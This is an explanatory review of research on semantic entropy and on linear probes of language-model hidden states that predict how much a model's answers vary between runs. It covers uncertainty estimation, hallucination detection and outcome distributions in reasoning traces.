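# Hidden-state probes that predict a language model's own sampling variability

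## Sampling variability, semantic entropy and linear probes

A large language model generates its answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model's sampling variability on a prompt is how much its answers differ in meaning from run to run. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. Given identical instructions, a model may answer correctly with KRAS G12C, a mutated protein, on one run and incorrectly with KRAS G12D on the next. Ten runs might produce G12C five times, G12D three times and an unrelated protein twice.

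Running a model ten times takes about ten times as much compute as running it once. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) reported in *Semantic Entropy Probes* that a single run is often enough to estimate roughly how much a model's answers would vary. They trained a simple classifier on the activations a model computes while processing a question, and the classifier predicted well above chance which questions would produce widely varying answers. This worked even with activations computed before the first word of the answer.

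Part of this is unsurprising, because the model's weights, the prompt and the sampling settings fix the probabilities of all possible answers before any answer exists. The activations from one run are part of the computation that produces this distribution, so some trace of its spread could well show up in them. The dispute is over what the trace represents. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty over meanings is internal to the model, and on that view the activations represent the model's own output distribution. They might instead represent how many answers are reasonable given the available evidence, whoever is answering. For many questions, the spread of the model's answers and the number of reasonable answers would rise and fall together. Or the classifier may have learned to use something cruder, such as the form of the question or a regularity in its training data.

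### From scores to answers

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step it takes in the prompt and whatever it has written so far and computes one score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which divides every score before the exponentials are taken. If three candidate tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first token's probability rises to 0.87 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at 2. At 0.1, the second token's probability is less than 1 in 20,000.

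Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs should agree. Either way, the model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats until it produces a marker that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it.

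The output distribution therefore depends on both the model and its sampling settings. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and restricted each step to the 50 most probable tokens and to the leading tokens that together held 90% of the probability. They used a temperature of 0.1 to generate the model's "best" answer, which they checked for correctness. They did not find their method particularly sensitive to such details, although Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, got their best results at an intermediate temperature of 0.5.

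### Hidden states, probes and AUROC

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to compute scores for the next token. Each layer takes one vector of numbers per token, updates it with information from the tokens before it, and passes the result to the next layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta that Kossen and colleagues studied, has 32 layers, so even a short question produces several hundred hidden states, each with 4,096 numbers. The model computes the next-token scores directly from only one of these, the last layer's hidden state for the most recent token.

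Probing hidden states requires choosing a layer and a token position. Kossen and colleagues tried every layer and two positions. The first was the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything, and the second was the last token of the answer, just before the end marker.

A linear probe is a simple linear classifier or regressor that researchers train to read a property from hidden states. In the usual classifier form, logistic regression, the probe multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the total into a probability:

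P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

Training adjusts the weights w to fit a set of labelled examples, while the language model itself stays unchanged. The test uses questions that were not in the training set. Researchers deliberately keep the probe simple because a powerful classifier might compute the property from other information in the hidden states. A linear probe can succeed only if the property, or something correlated with it, already lies roughly along one direction in the space of hidden states. Most problems with probes come from such correlates, because a probe with thousands of weights and often only hundreds or a few thousand training questions can easily learn a correlate instead of the property.

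The standard score for such a probe is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The score depends on what counts as a positive case, which in this literature is either a question the model answers wrongly or a question on which its answers vary from sample to sample. A probe can predict variation well and errors poorly, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

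### Why the entropy of word strings misleads

Entropy is the natural measure of scatter. If the outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Entropy computed directly over a model's answers treats differences in wording as differences in meaning. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats, and the model is uncertain about the city. If the answers are instead "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", with the same probabilities, the entropy is still 0.94 nats, even though the model names Paris 90% of the time. Counting the first two answers as one lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats. The problem is worse for longer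 answers, since a sentence can be paraphrased in many more ways than a single word.

### Semantic entropy, step by step

Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it further in *Nature*. The method samples several answers from a model, groups those with the same meaning, and computes the entropy over the groups.

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt, typically ten, changing only the random seed.
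2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. "Paris" alone entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails, and follows from, "The capital of France is Paris".
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' probabilities.

A second model makes the judgments in step 2. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to classify whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. They checked it against 300 generations they had labelled by hand, and it was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 instead. The method compares each new answer with one member of each existing group and adds it to the first group where the two answers entail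 each other. If there is no such group, the answer starts a new one.

For step 3 there are two options. When token probabilities are available, one can add up the probabilities of the sampled answers in each group and rescale the totals to sum to one. The discrete variant ignores token probabilities and uses each group's share of the sample. With M answers, of which nₖ fall in group k:

SE ≈ −Σₖ (nₖ / M) ln(nₖ / M)

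Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform similarly, and Kossen and colleagues used the discrete one to produce the labels for their probes. For ten answers, the discrete version gives the following values.

| How ten answers divide into groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10 (all alike) | 0 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.69 |
| 5 / 3 / 2 | 1.03 |
| ten groups of 1 (all different) | ln 10 ≈ 2.30 |

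The sotorasib example, with its 5/3/2 split, comes to about 1.03. No set of ten answers can score above 2.30.

Semantic entropy detects wrong answers reasonably well. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, against 0.691 for the entropy of word strings and 0.687 for an accuracy probe, a linear probe they trained to predict whether the model's answer was correct. The method is meant to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An error that the model learned from its training data and repeats on every run has a semantic entropy of zero, the same as a fact it reliably gets right.

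The grouping step can split answers that belong together or merge answers that should be kept apart. Llama 2 sometimes gave "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" as the launch date of BSkyB's digital service. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the procedure put the answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation. A blog post from the authors' research group, OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, describes a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about what encephalitis inflames. Whether two answers count as the same depends on the purpose of the question, and no entailment classifier can settle that in general.

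### Why ten samples give a coarse estimate

Ten answers can divide into groups of different sizes in only 42 ways, so the measure moves in jumps. One differing answer raises it from 0 to 0.33. Chance also has a large effect. If a model gives a second answer one time in ten, its true semantic entropy is 0.33, but about 35% of ten-run samples will not contain that answer and will score zero. The average estimate over all possible samples is roughly 0.27.

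That shortfall is systematic, because a sample can only undercount meanings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) calculate that under a simple model, in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples should miss at least one meaning when there are more than four. They then compared ten-sample estimates with values from 100 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the mean squared error was 0.68 on HotpotQA, a general question set, and 1.68 on BioASQ, a biomedical one. The second figure means a typical error of about 1.3 nats, more than the entropy of a 5/3/2 split. Some of the gap may come from the 100-sample values also using token probabilities, while the ten-sample estimates used only counts. Still, errors of this size matter for probes, which learn from ten-sample labels, because noise in the labels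 limits any probe's measured performance.

One correction comes from ecology, where researchers use the number of species seen exactly once in a survey to estimate how many species it missed. If ten answers form k groups, of which f contain a single answer, the estimated total number of groups is 10k / (10 − f). A 5/3/1/1 split has four groups, two of them with a single answer, so the estimate is five. McCabe and colleagues combined this idea with a measure of how similar the answers are, and cut the BioASQ error for Llama-3.1-8B from 1.68 to 0.80.

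*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) estimates semantic entropy with a Bayesian method. The method starts from a prior over the groups' probabilities and updates it with each sampled answer. The number of groups is also uncertain, so it has its own prior, taken from 200 training questions. The method also uses token probabilities to require that each meaning be at least as probable as the distinct sampled answers that express it combined. It computes the mean and variance of the entropy and keeps sampling until the variance is small enough, so it uses fewer samples on easy questions than on hard ones.

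On three models and four question sets, the Bayesian estimate matched the AUROC of the original method with 53% of the samples, according to the journal version by Ciosek and colleagues; their preprint gives 59%. The advantage is largest when there are few samples. For Llama 2 on TriviaQA, the Bayesian estimate reached an AUROC of 0.737 with two samples, against 0.670 for simple group shares, and 0.763 against 0.734 with five. One sample gave 0.688, because an answer with probability close to one leaves little probability for any other. Entropy computed from group shares is always zero with one sample, so it cannot rank questions. *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar saving for a later adaptive method, which needs about 50% fewer samples when few are drawn.

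Both groups measured success by how well their estimates flagged wrong answers. That is the right test for a user who wants a warning, but it does not show that the estimates are closer to the true entropy, which matters for training a probe on them.

### Missing knowledge and open outcomes

A model's answers may vary for two reasons. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more knowledge would remove it. Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, illustrate it with the seventh decimal digit of the square root of 2: GPT-4o mini answered 6, but the digit is 5. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even with full knowledge, because more than one outcome or answer is possible. Their example is tomorrow's temperature, which a model could not predict with certainty however much training data it had.

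Semantic entropy mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and researchers disagree about how to classify the result. Farquhar and colleagues say they do not distinguish the two kinds, though they attribute the errors they detect to a lack of knowledge. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) classes the same quantity as aleatoric. The disagreement is partly about definitions. In the standard Bayesian treatment, epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement among models that the training data would allow, and the scatter within any one model is aleatoric. Semantic entropy uses a single model, so by that convention everything it measures is aleatoric, even when the model is guessing at a digit it never learned. Neither this label nor the score shows whether a question has a settled answer. Semantic entropy is 1.03 both for ten guesses at the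 known target of sotorasib and for ten forecasts of tomorrow's temperature if each set splits 5/3/2.

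## How a semantic entropy probe is trained and what it predicts

To train a semantic entropy probe, Kossen and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to a fixed set of questions and grouped them by meaning. The trained probe could then score a new question without further sampling. The training labels depend only on how the model's samples divide into meanings, so a probe could be trained on any collection of questions, even if nobody knows the right answers.

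### One stored hidden state and ten samples

For each training question, Kossen and colleagues generated one answer by greedy decoding and stored the hidden states from that run. They then sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, with the same limits on improbable tokens that Farquhar and colleagues used. They grouped these ten answers by meaning and computed the discrete semantic entropy. Each training example pairs a hidden state from the greedy run with the entropy of the ten samples.

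The ten sampled answers therefore don't affect the hidden state. If a probe can predict how much those answers vary, it must be using information the model computed while processing the question or writing its greedy answer.

The questions came from four datasets: TriviaQA, BioASQ, SQuAD (a reading-comprehension set, used here without its passages) and NQ Open (real search-engine queries). For short answers, the prompt included five worked examples and told the model to answer as briefly as possible. These answers averaged about 15 characters. For long answers, the prompt told the model to answer in one complete sentence, about 100 characters. Kossen and colleagues used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-70B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 Mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, for short answers, and Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B for long ones. They collected 2,000 training pairs for short answers and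 1,000 for long ones.

### Splitting the scores into high and low

Semantic entropy is a number, but the probe is a classifier, so the training questions need a label of high or low. Kossen and colleagues chose the threshold that makes the two groups as uniform as possible. It minimises

Σ_low (H − mean_low)² + Σ_high (H − mean_high)²

where H is a question's semantic entropy, the first sum runs over questions below the threshold and the second over the rest. Algorithms that build regression trees choose their splits in a similar way.

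Suppose four questions have semantic entropies of 0, 0.33, 1.5 and 1.8. There are three ways to cut the ordered list in two.

| Low group | High group | Sum of squared distances from group means |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 1.5, 1.8 | 1.21 |
| 0, 0.33 | 1.5, 1.8 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0.33, 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.24 |

The middle cut is best by a wide margin. Its group means are 0.165 and 1.65. Any threshold between 0.33 and 1.5 produces this cut and gives the labels low, low, high, high.

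A "high" label is relative to the other training questions, so the same score could get a different label in an easier or harder set. Scores of 0 and 0.33 get the same label, while nearly equal scores on either side of the threshold get opposite labels. Since a ten-sample estimate can easily be off by a few tenths of a nat, some questions near the threshold will be mislabeled by chance. For long answers, Kossen and colleagues dropped training questions whose entropy fell between the 55th and 80th percentiles, which improved the probes slightly, though this wasn't necessary for Llama-3-70B. Splitting the questions into equal halves worked slightly worse than using the least-squares threshold. Soft labels, which replace high and low with a value between 0 and 1, did not improve the probes in early tests.

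Logistic regression then learns to separate the two groups. It outputs the probability that a question belongs in the high-entropy group, so it can still rank questions on a continuous scale, but it doesn't estimate the entropy itself. A score of 0.9 means that the question's entropy is very probably above the threshold, whether by a little or a lot.

For their averaged results, Kossen and colleagues joined the hidden states of five neighbouring layers, which gives a Llama-2-7B probe 20,480 weights, about ten times the number of training questions. A penalty on large weights keeps the regression from memorising the training set. They chose the five layers separately for each kind of probe, based on how well single-layer probes had done on familiar question sets. For Llama-2-7B, they used layers 28 to 32 for semantic entropy and 18 to 22 for accuracy.

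### Before the answer and after it

The hidden state at the last token of the prompt depends only on the prompt. A probe there can produce a score after a single pass through the model, so a system could decline a question before generating an answer. The hidden state at the last token of the greedy answer also reflects that answer. The label is the same at both positions because it is computed from the ten samples, but a probe at the later position can use extra evidence, such as whether the answer is a common name or an obscure one.

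At the end of the prompt, the last layer's hidden state determines the probabilities of the answer's first token. If the whole answer is a short name, that token may carry much of its meaning, and a model that is uncertain between several names will spread its probability over several first tokens. A full sentence often opens with a word like "The", whose probability indicates little about the content. Consistent with this, probes for short answers improved towards the last layers. Probes for long answers more often did best in the middle layers, which Kossen and colleagues attribute to the last layers being focused on predicting the next token.

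### How well the probes predict semantic entropy

For short answers, probes on the last answer token reached AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95 for telling high from low semantic entropy, depending on the model and the question set. Probes on the last prompt token scored slightly lower, but still well above chance. The long-answer probes for Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B also worked at both positions.

For Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, the AUROC was suspiciously high even in the early layers, where a model has done little of its processing. Kossen and colleagues concluded that the likely cause was yes/no questions, which only BioASQ contains in large numbers. Semantic entropy cannot exceed 0.69 nats on a yes/no question, but it can reach 2.30 on an open one. Llama-2-7B answered only 43% of BioASQ questions correctly, so its answers to the open questions presumably varied a good deal. A probe could then score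 well by recognising yes/no questions, without any information about what the model knows.

### The context experiment

Kossen and colleagues ran an experiment to check whether the probes relied on such correlates. Each TriviaQA question comes with a passage from which the answer is easy to extract. They normally left this passage out, but here they gave Llama-2-7B the questions both without the passage and with it placed before the question, and compared the probe's scores.

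With the passage, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its measured semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores clustered around 0.9 without the passage and shifted lower with it, although the probe's training data included no prompts with passages.

The baseline accuracy of 26% in this experiment is oddly low, since Kossen and colleagues elsewhere report 64.8% for Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA with short answers. A different prompt might explain the gap, and a prompt that produces worse answers would also produce more varied ones. The size of the drop may therefore be specific to this set-up, though its direction is unsurprising.

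The experiment rules out a probe that responds only to the question's topic or form, because the question was identical in both conditions and such a probe would have given the same score twice. But adding the passage changed several things at once. It made the model's answers more uniform, left only one reasonable answer for anyone who read it, lengthened the prompt, and changed the prompt's layout. A probe that tracked any one of these could have produced the drop in score. A passage of similar length that does not help with the question would have been a useful control.

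### Predicting wrong answers

A semantic entropy probe is mostly useful as a warning that an answer may be wrong. To test this, Kossen and colleagues compared semantic entropy probes with accuracy probes, which were trained to predict whether the greedy answer was correct. Both used logistic regression and training sets of the same size.

When the test questions came from the same set as the training questions, the two kinds of probe did about equally well. Across six combinations of model and answer length, the average difference in AUROC ranged from 2.8 points in favour of the semantic entropy probes to 2.0 points against them (a point is 0.01), and each kind was ahead in three combinations. This is a respectable result for the semantic entropy probes, which were trained without the correct answers.

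The semantic entropy probes did better on question sets they had not been trained on. Kossen and colleagues trained each probe on one question set, tested it on the others and averaged the results. The semantic entropy probes led by 10.5 points for Mistral-7B, 9.9 for Phi-3 Mini, 7.7 for Llama-2-7B and 6.2 for Llama-3-70B. For Llama-2-70B, which was tested with two answer lengths, they led by 7.9 and 2.2 points. The standard errors range from 0.4 to 3.5 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain, but its exact size is not. The layer-by-layer results for Llama-2-7B show a particularly large gap on BioASQ, the set with the yes/no questions, which may account for part of that model's average lead.

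Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that variability is a property of the model itself, so its hidden states should encode variability more directly than correctness, which depends on outside facts. The second is that accuracy probes learn features that go with correctness in only one question set, such as a subject area in which the model is usually right. As evidence for the first, they note that high semantic entropy was easier to predict than correctness from the same hidden states. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because semantic entropy would also be easier to predict if much of it followed from the form of the question, as it did on BioASQ. An accuracy probe also has a harder task because it must separate right answers from wrong ones that the model repeats every time.

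Semantic entropy itself, the entropy of word strings and p(True) all detected errors better than the probes on unfamiliar tasks. In p(True), the model reads ten of its own sampled answers and then judges whether a proposed answer is true. All three methods need ten extra answers per question, so they take more computation than a probe. Their accuracy drops little when the task changes, because the two entropy measures involve no training and p(True) uses only a few examples in its prompt. Kossen and colleagues expect more training data to narrow the probes' gap in accuracy, and more data is easy to get because the questions need no answer key.

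The five models date from 2023 and 2024 and are weak by 2026 standards. Even so, Llama-3-70B answered 88.5% of TriviaQA questions correctly when giving long answers, which leaves few errors for a probe to flag.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Predicting a model's performance from the question predates semantic entropy probes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question at temperature 1 and counted how many were correct. They then added a small output unit, which produced this probability at the last token of the question.

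If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 with the label "I don't know". With k correct answers, the training loss for a predicted probability p is

−k ln p − (30 − k) ln(1 − p)

which is smallest at p = k / 30. The model therefore learns to predict the share of its samples that will be right, 0.67 in this case. Kadavath and colleagues adjusted all of the model's weights during this training. That makes P(IK) different from a probe, because the training could have created the information as well as found it.

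The 52-billion-parameter model, trained on TriviaQA, separated questions it mostly got right from those it mostly got wrong with an AUROC of 0.864 on new TriviaQA questions. This ability carried over to some tasks much better than others. The second column of figures below is for a version trained on all the listed tasks except GSM8K.

| Test task | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on four tasks |
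|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| LAMBADA (supplying a passage's last word) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The probabilities were often far off on new tasks. On LAMBADA, the model trained on trivia gave low probabilities to almost all inputs. Larger models generalized better than smaller ones.

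Kadavath and colleagues also ran a version of the context experiment. Their P(IK) scores rose when they added a relevant source to a trivia question or a hint to a maths problem, even though the training had used bare questions. They also tried wrong and distracting hints and report that the scores responded appropriately. This is some evidence that added text doesn't always move such a score in the same direction.

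P(IK) measures correctness averaged over many samples, so it can be the same for two questions whose answers vary by different amounts. Suppose two questions each get five right answers out of ten. If the other five answers are all the same wrong name, the semantic entropy is 0.69. If they are five different wrong names, it is 1.50. Kadavath and colleagues give a more extreme example, which they credit to Owain Evans, of asking for a composite integer between 1 and 100. A model that picks integers at random will be right about three times in four. Its ten answers might all be different, which gives the highest possible semantic entropy even though the model hardly lacks knowledge.

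The P(IK) score might reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* compares two models of roughly equal ability that were trained on different text. Each model was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, and training each model on the other's record of right and wrong answers made its predictions slightly worse. Both effects suggest that the score partly reflects a model's knowledge of itself, but the second was small, and a good part of what P(IK) captures is probably shared difficulty.

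### Later methods that predict correctness

Much of the later work kept the single pass through the model and went back to correctness as the target. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, do without training altogether. They ask the model to reply yes or no to whether it can answer a given question accurately, and they read off the probability of "yes" before it replies. With h as the hidden state and w_yes and w_no as the weights the model uses to score the two words, this is

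P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_yes − w_no)·h))

The formula has the form of a linear probe, but its weights come from the model's own output layer instead of from labelled examples. Chen and colleagues compute it at every layer and at several tokens near the end of the question, then average the values, giving less weight to those farther from the last layer and the last token. They call this average Internal Confidence.

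They test Internal Confidence on whether the greedy answer is correct, although they describe it as measuring uncertainty. They leave out questions with open or subjective answers. They report that it beats several other methods that need no training across three models, but the gains from averaging are uneven. For Phi-3 Mini, Internal Confidence had an AUROC of 0.647 on TriviaQA and 0.607 on the science questions of SciQ, against 0.649 and 0.613 for the plain value at the last layer and token.

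*FacLens* (2025) describes a small probe trained to predict, from a model's hidden states for a factual question, whether the model will answer it wrongly. Different language models have similar hidden-state patterns for questions they will get wrong, so the probe can be transferred from one model to another, which reduces the training needed. The transfer also suggests that such a probe detects much that is common to the models, such as the obscurity of the subject, as well as what is particular to each.

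Two papers from August 2026 train probes to predict whether an answer was hallucinated, rather than semantic entropy. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) keeps the two token positions that Kossen and colleagues used. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested whether a linear probe is enough for this kind of label. Using paired examples from three models with around 7 billion parameters, they found that hallucinated and truthful examples differ mainly in their average hidden state. When they removed the single direction separating the two averages, detection fell to chance. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and matched or beat twelve more complex designs. Lee and colleagues limit their claims to the paired set-up, and their AUROC is not comparable with those for semantic entropy because the targets differ.

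Results are worse for long texts. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* reports that a model's output probabilities and entropy alone do not reliably beat random guessing at separating factual from hallucinated material in open-ended long responses. The target is again correctness, and the finding concerns quantities calculated from the model's output, so it does not show that a trained probe on hidden states would also fail. It does suggest that results from one-sentence answers, which Kossen and colleagues called "long", may not extend to whole paragraphs. A paragraph can contain many separate claims, and one number for the whole response cannot show which of them is wrong.

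### Later methods that predict variability

*SEReDeEP* (Wang, 2025) builds semantic entropy probes into an existing hallucination detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. The detector compares how much an answer draws on the documents with how much it draws on what the model learned in training. Wang replaces the detector's original measures with semantic entropy estimated by linear probes and reports a 3% to 10% improvement in detecting hallucinations. The probes are still trained on labels that measure variability, so this result shows that their scores are useful in a newer application but is only an indirect check on how accurately they track semantic entropy.

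Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, instead use variability to make large models run faster. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next piece of text and a large one checks it, which is quicker than having the large model write everything. The usual check compares tokens, so it rejects drafts that say the same thing in different words. Of the 20,496 pairs of drafted and checked reasoning steps they examined, 45.8% had the same meaning, and in more than half of those the usual check would have rejected the draft over wording.

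They therefore trained a predictor of semantic probability, the chance that a model will produce a given meaning next. For each context, they sampled 20 continuations and grouped them by mutual entailment, as in semantic entropy. Each continuation's label is its group's share of the 20. If the groups have 10, 6 and 4 members, the labels are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whereas semantic entropy would give the whole set a single score of 1.03. The input is the average of the hidden states over the continuation's tokens, so the predictor needs a continuation to score and cannot work from the question alone. The predictor is a three-layer neural network, which can pick up patterns that a linear probe would miss. In use, one predictor estimates the probability p that the large model would produce the drafted meaning, and another estimates the probability q for the small model. The system accepts the draft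 with probability min(1, p/q). If p is 0.3 and q is 0.6, it accepts the draft half the time.

The large models were DeepSeek-R1-32B and QwQ-32B, both trained to reason at length before answering. With the method, they ran 2.7 and 2.1 times as fast but lost 4.9% and 3.9% in accuracy. When Dong and colleagues replaced the predictions with random numbers, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy fell from 0.892 to 0.775 on AMC23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 0.573 to 0.308 on a set of graduate-level science questions. Predictors trained on mathematics worked nearly as well on science, and vice versa. Labeling 10% of the samples with the wrong group lowered accuracy on AMC23 to 0.866, and mislabeling 30% lowered it to 0.717, below the result with random numbers.

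Random numbers are a weak comparison, though. The results mainly measure the combined system's speed and accuracy in solving problems, which would also improve if the predictor had learned to recognise sound reasoning steps. The evidence that the hidden states encode the probability itself is a two-dimensional plot in which states with similar semantic probabilities cluster together.

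## Predicting how much reasoning models vary between runs

The semantic entropy probes of Kossen and colleagues predict variability for answers of a few words or a single sentence. Many newer models write hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, and the final answer depends on that reasoning. For example, a model asked for the British head of state will probably name Queen Elizabeth if it first writes "The current year is 2021" and King Charles if it writes 2024.

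Reasoning steps make it less clear where to put a probe. At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't taken any of the steps that will settle the answer. Just before the final answer, it has taken all of them, so the answer is nearly certain given the text, even if a fresh run would have ended differently. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to predict how much answers vary across fresh runs from the prompt or across continuations from a point partway through a run. The two are the same only at the start of a run.

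### Resampling from each token

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, developed a way to measure variability at every point of a run. They generate one answer, usually by greedy decoding, and call it the base path. At each token position they consider up to ten candidates for the next token, keeping those with a probability of at least 5%, and sample 30 complete continuations after each candidate. A cheaper model then extracts the final answer from each continuation. The result is an outcome distribution for position t, which gives each possible final answer a a probability:

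oₜ(a) = Σ_w P(w | text before t) × (share of continuations after w that end in a)

Suppose the next token is "9" with probability 0.6 and "8" with probability 0.4. All continuations after "9" end in answer A, while those after "8" end in A 20% of the time and B 80%. The outcome distribution at this position is 0.68 for A and 0.32 for B. If the model writes "9", the probability of A rises to 1.

The probability of each final answer before a token is sampled equals its average probability afterwards, weighted by how likely each possible token is. If one token would sharply raise the probability of an answer, some other possible tokens must therefore lower it. The entropy of the answer distribution falls on average as the reasoning proceeds, but it can rise in a particular run, for example when the model abandons a mistaken approach and starts again.

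Bigelow and colleagues weight each continuation by its probability. If the model already sampled the continuations in proportion to their probability, this weighting counts probability twice and makes the distributions look more concentrated than plain counts would.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks, with 30 questions from each. One HotpotQA question asked for an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome until the 34th token. There the model wrote "Mia Sara", who was born on June 19 of a different year, and the outcome distribution concentrated on her. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so a confidence score taken from the end of the answer would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

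Bigelow and colleagues used a statistical model to detect such sudden shifts and found at least one in 63% of the answers to a letter-manipulation task, 43% on MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects), 27% on the school maths problems of GSM8K and none on a simple coin-flip task. Some shifts came at tokens that look unimportant, such as an opening parenthesis in a maths solution. They also estimated the chance that a run finishes without the model sampling a token that greatly changes the outcome distribution, meaning a change equivalent to moving at least about 42 percentage points of probability from one answer to another. The average chance was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task.

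The method requires a lot of sampling. With 30 continuations per candidate, a 150-token answer with two probable candidates at each position needs 150 × 2 × 30 = 9,000 continuations, and Bigelow and colleagues used about a million tokens per base path. Applying the method to every position of an 8,000-token reasoning trace would take about a billion tokens, even with only one candidate at each position. Later researchers resample from selected points, or train a probe to predict the outcome distribution instead.

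### Which answers are competing

Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, estimated outcome distributions at selected points for sixteen open-weight models on four sets of questions with definite answers. They argue that entropy alone loses too much information. If a model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.8 and 18 a probability of 0.2, the entropy is 0.50 nats. If the probabilities later swap, the entropy stays the same, although 18 is now the more likely answer.

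Several numbers describe each trace. One is the effective number of answers, exp(H), where H is the entropy, which is about 1.65 in this example. Others are the number of times the leading answer changes and the point after which one answer stays above a chosen probability. In some traces the correct answer leads at the start and later loses its lead, while in others it takes the lead late. Models with similar accuracy can differ considerably in how often each pattern occurs.

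Most of the variation in these measures is within models. For the effective number of answers, about two-thirds of the total variance is between traces from the same model on the same set of questions. A probe that had learned only to identify the model and the kind of question would therefore miss most of the differences.

### Linear probes for the outcome distribution

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, tested whether hidden states can replace the resampling. They ran Bigelow's method on ten multiple-choice algebra problems from the AQuA dataset, using Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small Meta model prompted to think step by step. They then trained a linear probe to predict the outcome distribution at each token from that token's hidden state.

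The probe predicts a whole distribution, so they scored it with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If o is the true distribution and q the predicted one, this is

KL = Σₐ o(a) ln(o(a) / q(a))

The loss is zero for a perfect prediction and grows as the prediction gets worse. At layer 8, the probe had a loss of 0.11. Always predicting the most common answer gave 0.85, and always predicting equal probabilities gave 1.53. If the true distribution were an even split between two answers, predicting about 72% for one and 28% for the other would give a loss of 0.11.

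The text written so far may already show where an answer is heading, so another model could use it to predict the outcome. To test this, Zur and colleagues gave the same text to Google's Gemma-2 2B Instruct and trained a probe on its hidden states to predict Llama's outcome distribution. The Gemma probe's loss was 0.19 at the same layer. The Llama probe also stayed accurate in the later layers, while the Gemma probe got worse. Zur and colleagues conclude that Llama's activations may contain information about its future answers beyond what is in the text.

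The Gemma result also shows that much of the predictive information is in the text. A probe on Gemma-2 2B, which had no part in producing the answers, achieved almost 90% of the Llama probe's improvement over the most-common-answer baseline. The remaining difference of 0.08 is the evidence for information specific to Llama, but it could also arise because Gemma is a smaller model, has shorter hidden states (2,304 numbers against 3,072), or divides text into tokens differently. A comparison with a larger and more capable second model would have been more informative.

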